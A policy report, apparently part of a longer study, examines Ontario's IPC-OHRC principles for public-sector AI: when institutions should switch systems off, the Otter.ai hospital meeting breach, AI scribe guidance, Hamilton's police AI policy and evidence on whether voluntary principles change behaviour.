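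With a single enforcement body, Noor wouldn't have to split her complaint, and the body could act on errors that involve neither privacy nor discrimination. The main difficulty is that the principles are too general to enforce as written. A city couldn't know in advance how "understandable" its housing software has to be to avoid a penalty. The body would first need detailed rules, such as a duty to publish test results. It could also reach a different conclusion from the Human Rights Tribunal about the same software.

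The simplest solution would be for the legislature to let the IPC enforce future rules on testing, notice and documentation, and leave discrimination to the Tribunal. The IPC already investigates AI systems, so this would cost less than a new institution, though it would need more technical staff.

The IPC would also need stronger powers to investigate vendors. In 2024 it asked for the power to enter premises and question anyone under oath in privacy reviews under FIPPA, as it can under PHIPA. Bill 194 instead lets it demand records that an institution holds or controls. In the Waterloo case, the IPC got the software's manuals and Invenda's statement through the university. It still could not compel a company like Invenda to answer questions directly.

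## Safety, and when to switch a system off

Since no outside body can enforce all six principles, an institution usually has to decide for itself when an AI system has become too dangerous to use. The safety principle lists many harms the institution should watch for.

### What the safety principle covers

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to prevent AI systems from causing harm, even unintentionally, that infringes human rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. They also want institutions to monitor how AI systems affect human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment. A system can therefore be unsafe even if it uses no personal information and treats every group alike. Software that controls a city's storm sewers would be unsafe if it released sewage into a lake.

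An accurate system can still be unsafe. For example, a city's chatbot could give a man the correct address of the shelter where his former wife is hiding.

A safe system has to withstand accidents and attacks. In the sewer example, a water-level sensor might fail during a storm and report that the pipes are empty, or an intruder might break into the network and open the gates. Before relying on the software, the city could feed it false readings and hire security testers to try to break in.

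Under the principles, each new use of a system needs its own comprehensive assessment. Suppose a hospital has software that warns nurses when an adult's heart rate is dangerously high. A rate of 130 is alarming in a resting adult but normal in a baby, so the hospital would need to reassess the software before using it on babies. The two bodies do not define "new use", which is a problem for general-purpose tools. Civil servants find new uses for an office chatbot every day, and nobody could comprehensively assess them all. A workable rule would be to reassess a tool when it gets a new purpose, affects a new group of people or gains a new capability.

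### Can a language model show when something is wrong?

Under the principle, safe systems must also "make evident when they are producing unexpected outputs". This is feasible for software with a narrow task. The sewer software could sound an alarm whenever it orders a gate open in dry weather. Doing this is much harder for a language model, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

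The word "unexpected" is also ambiguous, because a correct diagnosis of a rare disease is unexpected and a wrong dose can look routine. The two bodies probably mean outputs that differ from what the system should produce, but a system that could always recognize those would be able to avoid most of its mistakes.

A hospital could look for doubtful sentences in an AI scribe's notes by checking the probability that the underlying model calculates for each piece of text, which some vendors let customers see. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. The hospital could also run the same recording through the scribe ten times. If the notes give three different doses, the dose is probably a guess. But if the scribe misinterprets a mumbled drug name the same way every time, the ten notes will agree and still be wrong. Asking the model to rate its own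 confidence adds little, because the rating is also generated text.

Checks outside the model work better for some errors. For example, ordinary software can compare each drug in the note with the transcript and the patient's prescriptions. This would catch a fabricated prescription but might miss an omitted symptom. The Principles apply the requirement to AI systems, not just models, so these checks should count toward meeting it.

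Even good checks miss some errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, and the checks flag 40 of them along with 95 sound notes. Only about 30% of the warnings are right, so doctors may start to ignore them. The other ten faulty notes carry no warning, and doctors may trust them more because of that. A language model can therefore meet the requirement only in part, and the hospital should tell doctors which kinds of errors the checks miss.

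Public descriptions of government AI rarely help readers judge whether a system is safe or when to switch it off. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries in the Canadian government's AI register. Many entries indicated uncertainty by calling the system a pilot or an experiment. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, even for error-prone tasks such as verifying identity documents, and some mentioned no limits. The researchers read the entries but did not test the systems, so some systems may give warnings that the register omits.

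### The stopping rule

The instructions for stopping a system appear in three parts of the Principles. Under the safety principle, an institution should turn off an unsafe system, temporarily or permanently, and review any harm to people. The accountability principle gives the job of pausing or retiring it to a named person, and adds invalid or unreliable operation as a reason. The section on the life cycle covers retirement and record keeping. Together, they give roughly this sequence:

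| Step | What the institution does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Finds that the system is unsafe, invalid or unreliable, or keeps producing unexpected outputs | All three parts |
| Pause | Has the named person turn the system off for now | Safety, accountability |
| Review | Finds out whom the system harmed and what went wrong | Safety, life cycle |
| Repair | Sends the system back to an earlier stage and tests it again | Life cycle |
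| Retirement | Takes the system out of use if nobody can correct the fault or it has reached the end of its life | Accountability, life cycle |
| Afterwards | Keeps the system, its data and its past outputs as the law requires | Life cycle |

The two commissions do not number these steps, and an institution could retire a dangerous system immediately. The triggers for retirement are best read as alternatives, because the one in the section on the life cycle covers only a system that "routinely" produces unexpected outputs that nobody can correct. If sewer software flooded a neighbourhood once in two years, the failure would not be routine, but the city should still turn the software off.

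Repairing a system can mean rebuilding most of it. Epic, a US medical software company, sold several hundred hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that independent researchers found flaws in the model, and that Epic released a second version that used different inputs and predicted a different outcome. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. A hospital that installed the new version should test it from the beginning, as it would a new system.

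### Gaps in the rule

The Principles set no threshold for "unsafe", so an institution should choose its own before launch. For example, a hospital could check 100 notes a month and pause its AI scribe if three or more contain a wrong drug. If the usual error rate is 1%, this rule would stop the scribe needlessly in about 8% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule would miss the problem in about 12% of months. A larger sample would reduce both figures.

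The principles also set no deadlines. The named person could take a month to pause a system, and the pause could last for years without a decision. Kosseim's recommendation to McMaster was more specific. She recommended that the university stop using the exam software unless the vendor promptly gave a written undertaking. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt sunset clauses for systems that make decisions about people. Such a clause would end the use of a system on a fixed date unless the institution renewed it.

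The rule also includes no plan for services that have come to depend on a system. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its hotline staff shortly before activists revealed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. Johnson and colleagues recount that the association accused one critic of lying, then retracted the accusation and took the chatbot down. By then, the association no longer had the staff who could have taken over from the chatbot.

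Even when the staff are still there, they may have lost the skill to do the task themselves. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this "capability debris", one of six kinds of damage that can outlast a withdrawn system. The argument is mainly conceptual, but it suggests a practical test of whether staff could do the task competently today without the software.

The two commissions do not say how to weigh the harm of switching a system off. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario has listed reducing "code blue" (cardiac arrest) alerts and shortening emergency waits as uses of AI in health care. A hospital that switches off such a system may lose these benefits.

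### When stopping also does harm

Suppose a hospital uses software that analyzes vital signs and blood tests and warns nurses when a patient may be about to collapse. Each month, 100 patients deteriorate seriously, 20 of them on the kidney ward. With the software, nurses notice 80% of the 100 in time. They noticed 60% before the hospital bought it. They are now out of practice and would notice only 50% without it.

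One day, the laboratory changes the units in which it reports a kidney test, and the software stops giving warnings on the kidney ward. Nurses there assume that no warning means no danger, and notice only 30% of the patients in time. The hospital could do several things while it waits for a repair:

| Choice | Noticed on the kidney ward (of 20) | Noticed on other wards (of 80) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
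| Leave the software on everywhere | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Turn it off everywhere | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Turn it off on the kidney ward only | 10 | 64 | 74 |

Turning the software off everywhere follows the rule most literally but is the worst choice, because nurses would miss 20 more patients a month than if the hospital did nothing. But doing nothing puts the whole burden on kidney patients, many of whom have a disability under the Code. The hospital should turn the software off on the kidney ward only. The Principles are consistent with this, because they call for a separate assessment of each new use and so treat safety as depending on where an institution uses a system. The hospital should also act quickly, because with each week of delay nurses on the kidney ward miss about one patient they would otherwise have noticed in time.

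At first, the hospital might not know how far the fault had spread. Let *q* be the probability that it affects every ward. If it does, turning the software off on the kidney ward alone would leave nurses noticing only 34 patients, because they would notice 30% of those elsewhere. If it does not, they would notice 74. The expected number is

34*q* + 74(1 − *q*) = 74 − 40*q*

Turning the software off everywhere gives 50, so it is the better choice if *q* is above 60%. If nurses had regularly practised working without the software and could notice 60% of patients, the same calculation would give 76 − 40*q*, against 60 for turning it off everywhere, and the hospital should turn it off everywhere if *q* is above 40%. Practising without the software therefore makes it reasonable to stop sooner, on weaker evidence.

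These figures depend on the assumptions that every missed patient matters equally and that the hospital knows how well its nurses perform. The hospital could find out how well they perform by running drills before anything goes wrong.

### The hospital meeting that an AI tool recorded

An institution may also need to stop a tool it never chose. On 23 September 2024, liver specialists at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients. Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes and summarizes meetings, joined and recorded the meeting without notice. The IPC (2025) described the case, file HR24-00691, in a letter to the unnamed hospital.

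The tool belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy, and nobody had removed him from the recurring invitation after he left, so the meeting was still in his personal calendar in September 2024. That month, he installed Otter.ai on his own device and, according to DWW's *An Otter Disaster*, opened the account with the same email address. The tool found the link in his calendar and joined the meeting.

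The hospital discovered the recording only because the tool emailed participants a summary and a link to the transcript. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told everyone to delete the email. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former doctor confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his accounts and devices, but did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording.

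On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the IPC and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent a letter to the estate trustee of one. It knew of no trustee for the other, so it put the letter in that patient's electronic record. It later blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network, and added AI to its staff training and its information technology policy.

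In its letter of 27 October 2025, the IPC recommended eight further measures:

- Ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patients' information.
- Delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with anyone who received it elsewhere.
- Have the privacy office contact outside companies immediately in similar breaches.
- State more clearly that staff must use only approved devices for hospital work.
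- Check that people who leave lose all access at once, including calendar invitations.
- Make hosts admit each participant to online meetings about patients from a virtual lobby.
- Bring the hospital's rules on AI scribes into line with IPC guidance, including human oversight, continued testing and contractual safeguards.
- Tell staff that privacy breaches can also lead to administrative penalties under PHIPA.

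The IPC asked for an update by 27 January 2026, six days after the Principles came out.

The law firm Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) rightly treats the case as an example of the risks of unapproved AI tools, but a better approval policy would hardly have helped, because the doctor no longer worked at the hospital. The firewall probably wouldn't have stopped the recording either, since it blocks people from using such tools on hospital premises. Removing him from the invitation would have prevented the breach. A meeting lobby might have too, if the host had noticed an unfamiliar participant.

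In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa treats Otter.ai as an agentic tool, meaning one that can act by itself, and sees lessons for other sectors. Nobody at the hospital chose to record that meeting. The tool used calendar access that the calendar's owner had given it earlier, and then sent the results to other people. As far as the letter shows, it did not malfunction, so even a perfect warning about unexpected outputs would not have helped.

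The stopping rule assumes that an institution can turn a system off. The hospital could not turn off someone else's account, so it could only withdraw the tool's access and ask for the data back. Institutions therefore need to control what tools that act on their own can access, as well as the tools themselves. If a university lets an AI agent schedule meetings, it should limit the agent to the calendars it needs, set that access to expire and log the agent's actions. It should also require a person's approval before the agent records anyone or sends information outside the university.

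### Why public bodies abandon automated systems

Public bodies have stopped using many systems, though usually after they were already in operation. The most detailed count comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Canada, the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents in 2020, then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. A system could have several reasons:

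| Reason | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

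Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, mostly on face recognition. Of the other 43, governments stopped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 (72%) only after putting them into use. Media criticism played a part in 17 of those 31 cases, and a government review or legal challenge in 18.

Later research found a similar pattern in public cases but a different one inside organizations. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a database of AI controversies and found 91 systems that public bodies or companies had abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, were a factor in 81 cases. They also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Problems in development,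 such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three.

The survey is small, but the difference makes sense, because a database of controversies contains systems that caused a scandal, and a project that a ministry drops over poor data rarely makes the news. For the same reason, none of these figures shows what share of all AI systems fail. They do support the decision to make unreliability, as well as danger, a reason to stop, since doubts about whether a system worked were the most common reason in the Data Justice Lab's count.

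Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that when courts or regulators forced a stop, it often took years. They chose the campaigns partly because enough public information existed to build a timeline. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, most of them by choice. Oregon's human services department decided within two weeks of a critical news story to drop software that screened reports of child abuse. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care benefits, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than US$40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

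Redden and colleagues found that Australia's "robodebt" program, which wrongly accused people of owing money for benefits, and a similar system in Michigan continued for years despite reviews, lawsuits and press coverage. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate its trial of software that predicted burglaries, and decided not to continue. Giving a named person the power to stop a system might lead to more decisions like this, but none of these studies tested that. The person would also need independent evidence and protection from managers who want to keep the system.

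### Records and remedies after retirement

Turning a system off does not undo its past decisions, and most owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues did not reconsider those decisions. One exception was in the United Kingdom, where exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, the state paid US$460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

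The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long the harm can last. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Frimpong recounts that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and that many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government promised compensation, but in 2021, two years after it stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received any.

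An institution needs records to find such people. The IPC and OHRC want it to keep the system, the data and past outputs "as lawfully required", but don't say for how long. Ontario's privacy regulations generally require provincial institutions to keep personal information for at least a year after using it, and a city council can set a shorter period. Suppose a city's software wrongly denies someone help with rent in March 2027, and an audit finds the fault in June 2028. By then, the city may have lawfully destroyed the records that would identify that person.

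An institution should therefore suspend routine deletion when it pauses a system, rather than waiting until the system is retired. Frimpong recommends preserving outputs, decision logs and a copy of the data at the start of any withdrawal. If a vendor hosts a language model, the institution usually can't keep the model itself, but it can keep the inputs and outputs, its instructions to the model, the version number if it has one, and its test results. The privacy principle still applies to these files, so the institution should restrict access to them and delete them once the review is over and the legal deadlines have passed.

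The city should also look for copies of the system's results elsewhere. If the system marked an applicant as a possible fraud, the label may remain in her file, where the next caseworker will see it, so the city has to correct the file as well as stop the system.

Frimpong's full protocol also covers compensation, retraining staff and naming someone to handle the remaining problems. Frimpong concedes that institutions have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to collect evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong therefore proposes that regulators or large buyers require it, with some legal protection for honest reporting. The Principles provide neither, though Ontario could write the requirement into its contracts with AI vendors.

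People also need to know that a retired system existed. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to list a retired AI use in one more annual inventory, after which they may drop it. One year is short for someone who learns late that a decision was wrong. An Ontario institution could leave the system's entry on its website, with the dates of use and a contact for people who think the system affected them.

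## How the principles have been used since January 2026

Since January 2026, other bodies have begun to use the Principles, most clearly in citations and one policy. Citing the Principles doesn't commit anyone to following them, but an institution that copies them into a policy can bind its staff to them. If a regulator or tribunal applies them in a decision, institutions learn what a principle requires in a real dispute, such as how much testing a hospital should have done.

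Some documents cite the Principles only briefly. *Bridging the Gap*, a document on ethical oversight of AI, lists them in its references, and the OHRC referred businesses to them in its warning about surveillance pricing. The IPC used them much more extensively within a week of their release.

### The AI scribe guidance

On 28 January 2026, the IPC published *AI Scribes: Key Considerations for the Health Sector*, with a checklist for applying it. The guide is 35 pages long, according to BetaKit's *As AI scribes flood healthcare, experts stress need for responsible adoption*. It outlines the six principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario released guidance on AI scribes*, and turns them into detailed advice. The guide shows what the IPC thinks the Principles mean for a clinic, but the IPC also helped write the Principles, so the guide is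 not evidence that they influenced anyone else.

The IPC arranged the guide by role, with one part on internal governance and others for those who develop, buy or use scribes. Minutti (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation for the IPC, outlined these parts, and Torkin Manes' *Responsible Use of AI Scribes in the Health Care Sector* summarized the checklist. The advice for a clinic that buys a scribe can be sorted by principle:

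| Principle | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Examine the vendor's evidence on performance, review the notes for accuracy and keep monitoring the scribe |
| Safe | Check the vendor's cyber security, and be able to pause or deactivate the scribe if it produces harmful notes |
| Privacy protective | Assess the privacy risks, sign a strong contract, get patients' consent and store records securely |
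| Human rights affirming | Ask how the vendor guards against bias, and watch for bias in use |
| Transparent | Tell patients why it uses the scribe, what the vendor receives, who keeps recordings and whether data leaves Canada |
| Accountable | Set up a governance committee, name a contact person and handle complaints |

The clinic should first determine whether a scribe is the best solution to its problem, much as ministries are meant to do under the Directive. If three doctors spend every evening typing notes, better templates or a part-time typist might help enough without the need to record patients.

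The IPC also warns clinics not to rely entirely on someone else's checks. A clinic may consider the assessments behind a list of approved vendors, but Minutti explains that it must still do its own due diligence. Supply Ontario's list has problems besides the errors in the test notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five did not submit the required threat and privacy assessments. A clinic should therefore ask its vendor for these documents, even during a free trial, because PHIPA still applies.

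Consent is the most debatable part of the guide. The IPC reasons that no provision of PHIPA explicitly lets an AI scribe collect, use or disclose health information without consent, so clinics generally need it. The law firm BLG (2026) points out that health care providers do not normally ask for consent to use a particular technology. For example, a doctor who switches to new record-keeping software does not ask each patient first.

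An AI scribe captures details the doctor would leave out. A patient might mention her sister's drinking while explaining why she sleeps badly. The doctor would write "poor sleep, family stress", but the recording includes everything she said and may go to a vendor. The IPC is right to want patients to know this. As a best practice, it recommends getting express consent and noting it in the patient's record, in line with what several of the professions' regulatory colleges require. The checklist also covers telling patients about alternatives, so a patient who says no should still get her appointment, with the doctor typing the note.

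Other parts of the guide are hard for a small clinic to follow. A governance committee with members from several disciplines makes sense in a hospital, but a practice with two doctors and a receptionist can hardly form one. Such a practice also can't easily detect bias. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes for most patients and 10% for those with a strong accent. A doctor who sees 40 patients with strong accents in a month should expect four notes with serious errors instead of two. But even at the 5% rate, four or more would occur by chance in about one month in seven. Only a large buyer or the vendor could collect enough notes to find the problem quickly.

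The guide and checklist are not binding, but much of their advice explains duties under PHIPA. Torkin Manes warns that poor oversight of a scribe can create legal risks.

Supply Ontario could give the guide more influence than individual clinics can. In its reply to the audit, it promised to review the IPC's guidelines and adopt best practices for buying scribes. It also said that in future AI purchases it would require vendors to provide bias test results. If it does, clinics will be able to start with test results they could not have produced themselves.

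### The Hamilton police policy

The Hamilton Police Service Board, which oversees the police in a city west of Toronto, has adopted the Principles rather than only citing them. Its *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026), which took effect on 23 July 2026, includes the sentence "The Board adopts the following IPC-OHRC Principles and ensures they are adhered to", and then lists the main sentence of each principle almost word for word. Ontario's policing act lets police boards set policies for their services, so the chief now has to follow the Principles, which were only advice in January.

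The IPC and OHRC wrote that institutions "should" have a strong governance structure, and the board changed this to "shall". The board also weakened the text by changing "institutions using AI systems" must prevent and remedy discrimination to "AI systems must prevent and remedy discrimination effectively". This is probably a mistake, since software cannot compensate someone whom officers wrongly stopped. The chief's separate duty to address bias partly makes up for the weaker wording.

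The board copied only the main sentences and wrote its own detailed rules. These match the rest of the Principles in some places and leave gaps in others:

| Subject | The Principles | Hamilton's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person who can intervene | Human review and approval of all outputs |
| Public information | A public account of each system | A public registry and a yearly public report |
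| Testing | Independent testing standards | Evidence based on industry standards, not necessarily independent |
| Opting out | A human decision on request if the risk is high | No opt-out, but a way to review and correct decisions |
| Stopping | Turn off unsafe, invalid or unreliable systems and review any harm | The chief must prohibit systems that pose a serious risk or harm the community |
| Protest | No undue targeting of people in social movements | A general duty to follow the Charter |
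| Whistleblowers | Protection from reprisal | No provision |

The missing opt-out matters less because the board allows AI only to support decisions. Under the policy, AI "must not replace human judgment, professional discretion, or legal accountability". As with other human review, this requirement protects people only if officers really question the software's output.

The omission on protest is more serious because police are among the institutions most likely to use AI on a crowd, and the IPC and OHRC specifically warned about this. The Charter still protects protesters in Hamilton, but an officer who reads only the policy will not learn that running face recognition on everyone at a march could be a problem.

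The strongest part of the policy is its timing. Suppose a company offers the police a free three-month trial of software that searches for faces in video. The chief must assess the risks before accepting, even though no money changes hands. If the risk is moderate, high or critical, the chief also needs the board's approval. The report to the board has to cover:

- the need for the software and how it would improve on current practice;
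- its risk level and the reasons for going ahead anyway;
- the findings of a privacy impact assessment and the human rights assessment;
- how it works, where its training data came from, and evidence that it is accurate and secure;
- the vendor's record on security, privacy and ethics;
- the cost.

Where appropriate, the chief must also tell the public about the software before using it, and report to the board on what people said.

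All of this depends on the risk rating, but the policy does not define the risk levels. If the police rated the face search software as low risk, they would not need the board's approval. The board argued in a background paper attached to the policy that it should act because a board cannot oversee a technology for which it has never "defined risk categories". The policy also forbids any new system with "a real risk of significant harm to the community", yet it allows the board to approve systems with a critical risk. The board should explain how a system could be a critical risk without being a real risk of significant harm.

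The Principles were probably not the only influence on the policy. The background paper mentions the Toronto police board's published inventory and risk framework, which the board adopted in 2022, almost four years before the Principles. Hamilton may have taken its registry and risk levels from there. The paper also says that a policy with documented assessments helps the police show due diligence if someone brings a human rights complaint or Charter challenge. Other institutions have the same practical motive to adopt non-binding principles.

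### The national resolution on health care

The Principles have also influenced regulators outside Ontario. On 15 September 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*, which they released on 29 October. They cited the Principles and the scribe guide among recent guidance from several provinces, and called on everyone involved to follow the same six principles when using AI.

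The six core principles in the privacy regulators' 2026 resolution match the Ontario list too closely to be a coincidence. One of the six is "human rights affirming", whereas the regulators' 2023 principles for generative AI dealt with discrimination only as a special consideration. The idea may not have come from the Principles alone, since the Ontario government's Directive uses the same phrase and Ontario's commissioner is one of the regulators who issued the resolution.

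The resolution does not bind anyone either. Its main demand is for binding law, as the release from Canada's FPT privacy regulators makes clear. They want governments to:

- review, amend or adopt laws so that AI in health care meets the six principles;
- consult the local privacy regulator when drafting them;
- involve the public, especially vulnerable and marginalized people;
- legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have an effective system for governing it.

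Ontario could do part of this for hospitals by making the missing AI regulations under EDSTA. EDSTA does not cover family doctors in private practice, so the legislature would probably have to amend PHIPA as well.

The regulators also give developers more specific instructions than the Principles do. A company that makes an AI scribe should know where its training data came from and that it obtained the data lawfully. It should make the most protective privacy settings the default and avoid designs that push people into giving up their privacy. It should also make its systems easy to audit and test in real conditions, and give clinics and patients a way to challenge their output.

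If a hospital wants to train a model on its patients' scans, a research ethics board has to approve the study, but the board's members may know little about AI. The regulators also want the boards to learn how to review such studies, and national research agencies to write more detailed ethics rules for them.

They also promised to coordinate enforcement where possible. This could matter more to vendors than the resolution itself, because a company that sells the same AI scribe in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia might face one joint investigation instead of three separate ones.

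### The civil service before the Principles

None of these documents shows that institutions now use AI differently. The best evidence of how they used it before the Principles comes from the Auditor General of Ontario, whose audit of the civil service covered January to November 2025. The audit's findings are a baseline for later comparison.

The audit found that many civil servants were using AI that the government had not approved:

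| Measure | Finding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who visited AI websites | 12,000 of about 55,000 | April to August 2025 |
| AI websites they visited | About 400 | April to August 2025 |
| Websites rated unsafe or unsecured | 244, or about 60% | April to August 2025 |
| Share of generative AI use on the approved tool, Copilot Chat | About 6% | 22 April to 18 August 2025 |
| Staff who had completed the AI training course | 1,800 of 55,000, or 3% | January 2024 to August 2025 |

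The 60% figure is a share of websites rather than visits, so a site that one person opened once counts as much as a site that thousands used every day. A Microsoft security tool scored the sites from zero to ten, and the auditors counted a score of five or less as unsafe. The 94% of use that went to other generative AI sites was unapproved, but some of those sites may have been reasonably secure.

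The audit also does not show that anyone leaked personal information. The ministry responsible for AI could see which sites staff visited but not what they did there. This is a serious weakness in itself, because the ministry would not have known if someone had uploaded, for example, a spreadsheet of health card numbers.

Copilot Chat, the approved tool, protects government data when staff use it through Microsoft's browser, which signs them in automatically. Staff who opened it in Chrome without signing in could bypass that protection, and Microsoft might then use what they typed to train its models.

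The ministry was slow to act on at least one known risk. The federal and British Columbia governments blocked an AI website in February 2025 over privacy and security concerns. Ontario warned its staff that month but did not block the site until March.

The government also did not fully follow its own Directive, which requires ministries to choose AI systems trained and tested on representative data. For the face recognition service that verifies people's identity, the ministry relied on two reports from the vendor. The first covered 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small". The second, on whether the service could detect fake faces, included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for better testing or for monitoring bias after the launch.

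Ministries also submit AI projects to a central committee for endorsement, but the government had not decided who would track a project afterwards, or how. A system could therefore get worse after endorsement without anyone being responsible for noticing.

The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI sites, started work on regular risk checks and tested the identity service with diverse users. It was still deciding how to make sure all staff take the training. It also reported that Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 users a month.

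The ministry's figure of 23,000 cannot be compared with the audit's 6%, because the ministry counted people, while the audit measured Copilot Chat's share of all generative AI use. If those 23,000 people use Copilot once a month and another chatbot every day, the share may hardly have changed. The auditors have not verified any of the replies and plan to do so in a follow-up report after two years.

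The Directive was binding throughout the audit, but staff still mostly used unapproved tools. This does not prove that the rules failed, since the Directive had only been in force since December 2024. It does suggest that publishing a rule achieves little unless staff know about it and the institution checks whether they follow it. This should apply even more to non-binding principles.

### Whether voluntary principles change behaviour

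Research on whether codes of ethics change decisions is limited and not very encouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of a large professional association for computing. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices, and told some of them to consider the code. Those participants' answers did not differ significantly from the control group's.

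The experiment had a proper comparison, but the choices were hypothetical and the participants had only just seen the code. It also tested individuals, whereas a hospital that adopts the Principles can change its contracts and procedures, which affect even staff who have never read the Principles.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored 16 AI companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made to the US government. The average score was about half of the possible points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security. The study had no measurements from before the promises, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

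King and Lenox found in 2000 that chemical companies in a voluntary environmental program, which had no penalties at the time, improved more slowly than those outside it. The Principles may work better where they explain privacy law that the IPC can enforce, but perhaps not where they go beyond the law, as they do on independent testing.

### How to measure an effect in Ontario

A study in Ontario would do best to measure something that the Principles recommend but no law requires, such as whether a town has named a person who can switch off its AI systems. Privacy impact assessments would be a poor choice because they become mandatory for municipalities in January 2027, so their number would rise anyway.

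The study would also need a comparison group, since interest in AI policies is growing everywhere. British Columbia would not be ideal, at least for clinics, because its privacy commissioner released guidance on scribes on the same day as Ontario's, according to Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes*. Towns in Manitoba might be better. Suppose dated policies show that 20% of Ontario towns had named such a person in 2025 and 40% had in 2027, while the share in Manitoba rose from 18% to 30%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

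(40 − 20) − (30 − 18) = 8 percentage points

If the researchers drew a separate sample of 100 towns in each province each year, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, so they could not tell this effect from chance. They would also have to assume that the two provinces would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

A randomized trial would avoid that assumption. The IPC could offer training on the Principles to a randomly chosen half of Ontario's 444 municipalities, and to the other half a year later. If 20% of the municipalities still waiting for training had named someone by then, the trial would have just over an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 32% among those offered it first. The trial would measure the effect of the training, not of publishing the Principles, but that is arguably more useful to know because the IPC can still decide how much help to give.

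In either study, the researchers should also interview staff and examine records of faults. A town can quickly name someone to switch off its systems, but the appointment means little if that person doesn't know the systems exist.
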